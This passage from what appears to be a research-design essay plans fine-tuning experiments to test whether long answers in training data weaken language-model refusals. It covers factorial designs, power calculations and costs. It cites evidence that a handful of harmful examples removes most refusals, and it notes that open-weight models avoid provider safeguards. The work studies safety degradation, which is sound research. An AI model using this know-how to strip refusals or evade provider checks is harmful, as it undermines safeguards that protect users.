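The remaining argument for length in the six-dataset study is that longer harmful answers give the model more harmful text to imitate. Testing it requires a factorial design, which combines every level of one property with every level of another. Each source dataset would have four versions: short or long answers, with or without a small share of compliant answers to harmful requests. If L is 1 for long answers and H is 1 when harmful examples are present, then

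ASR = a + b·L + c·H + d·L·H.

Here b is the effect of length in harmless data, c is the effect of harmful examples when answers are short, and d is the extra effect of length when harmful examples are present. The rival explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Effect of length in harmless data (b) | Extra effect with harmful examples (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Long answers weaken refusals by themselves | Positive | Any value |
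| Long answers supply more harmful text | Zero | Positive, but smaller once total tokens are equal |
| Length only marks harmful datasets | Zero | Zero |

With three seeds, the design takes 120 runs. The estimate of d is the difference between two differences, so it includes the noise in four averages. If d also has a standard deviation of 4 points across datasets, the standard error of its estimate is √((16 + 4·25/3)/10) ≈ 2.2 points, and the smallest detectable value is about 6 points. The effect of length, averaged over the harmless and harmful versions, has a smaller standard error of 1.6 points.

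With too many harmful examples, the attack success rate (ASR) would be so high that longer answers could hardly raise it. Qi and colleagues undid most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals with only ten. A pilot should find a share of harmful examples that produces an intermediate ASR. The harmful examples should also come from different collections. If the same hundred went into all ten datasets, any conclusion about long harmful answers would rest on one collection, and the other nine datasets would be pseudoreplicates.

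The versions without harmful examples need other examples to replace them. Using ordinary questions would change the topic of the prompts. Using refusals to the same harmful requests would keep the prompts fixed but add some safety training, so the measured difference would include both the damage from compliance and the benefit of refusal. Either choice is defensible if the protocol states it.

### Cost and other models

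These experiments are affordable. Reber and colleagues paid about $60 to have GPT-4o rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice. At that price, the 30,000 rewrites needed for short, long and placebo versions of ten 1,000-example datasets would cost about $36 if the texts are of similar length. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, paying $17.42 for a run on Alpaca and $37.95 for a run on Dolly, which had the same number of examples but more tokens. Sixty such runs would cost between about $1,000 and $2,300, but the proposed runs use much less data. Using an open-weight model would also avoid the safeguards that OpenAI apparently adds. Checking that the rewrites preserve the content would probably take more effort, since people have to read a sample of them.

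Extending the result to other datasets or models is harder. *Transporting* distinguishes generalisability, whether a finding holds in the population the sample came from, from transportability, whether it holds in a different population. Drawing the ten datasets at random from the list of eligible ones would support generalising to that list, but the design doesn't support claims about other models. Training on risky rather than prudent financial advice lowered Llama's score by 41 points in Kaplan's experiment, but lowered Qwen's, with reasoning on, by only 6.

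The same 60 runs could cover three models with one seed each. If the effect of length varies between models with a standard deviation of 4 points, and ignoring effects specific to one pairing of model and dataset, the standard error for models in general is

√(1.8² + 4²/3) ≈ 2.9 points,

so the smallest detectable effect rises from 5 points to about 8. Three models also give a very poor estimate of how much models differ. A researcher has to choose between a fairly precise answer about one model and a rough answer about many.

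A company that plans to fine-tune one model on one dataset doesn't need results that generalise to other models or datasets. It can make a short and a long version of its own data and train on each with eight seeds. With σ = 5 points, the standard error of the difference is 5 · √(2/8) = 2.5 points, so these 16 runs would be enough to detect a difference of about 7 points.
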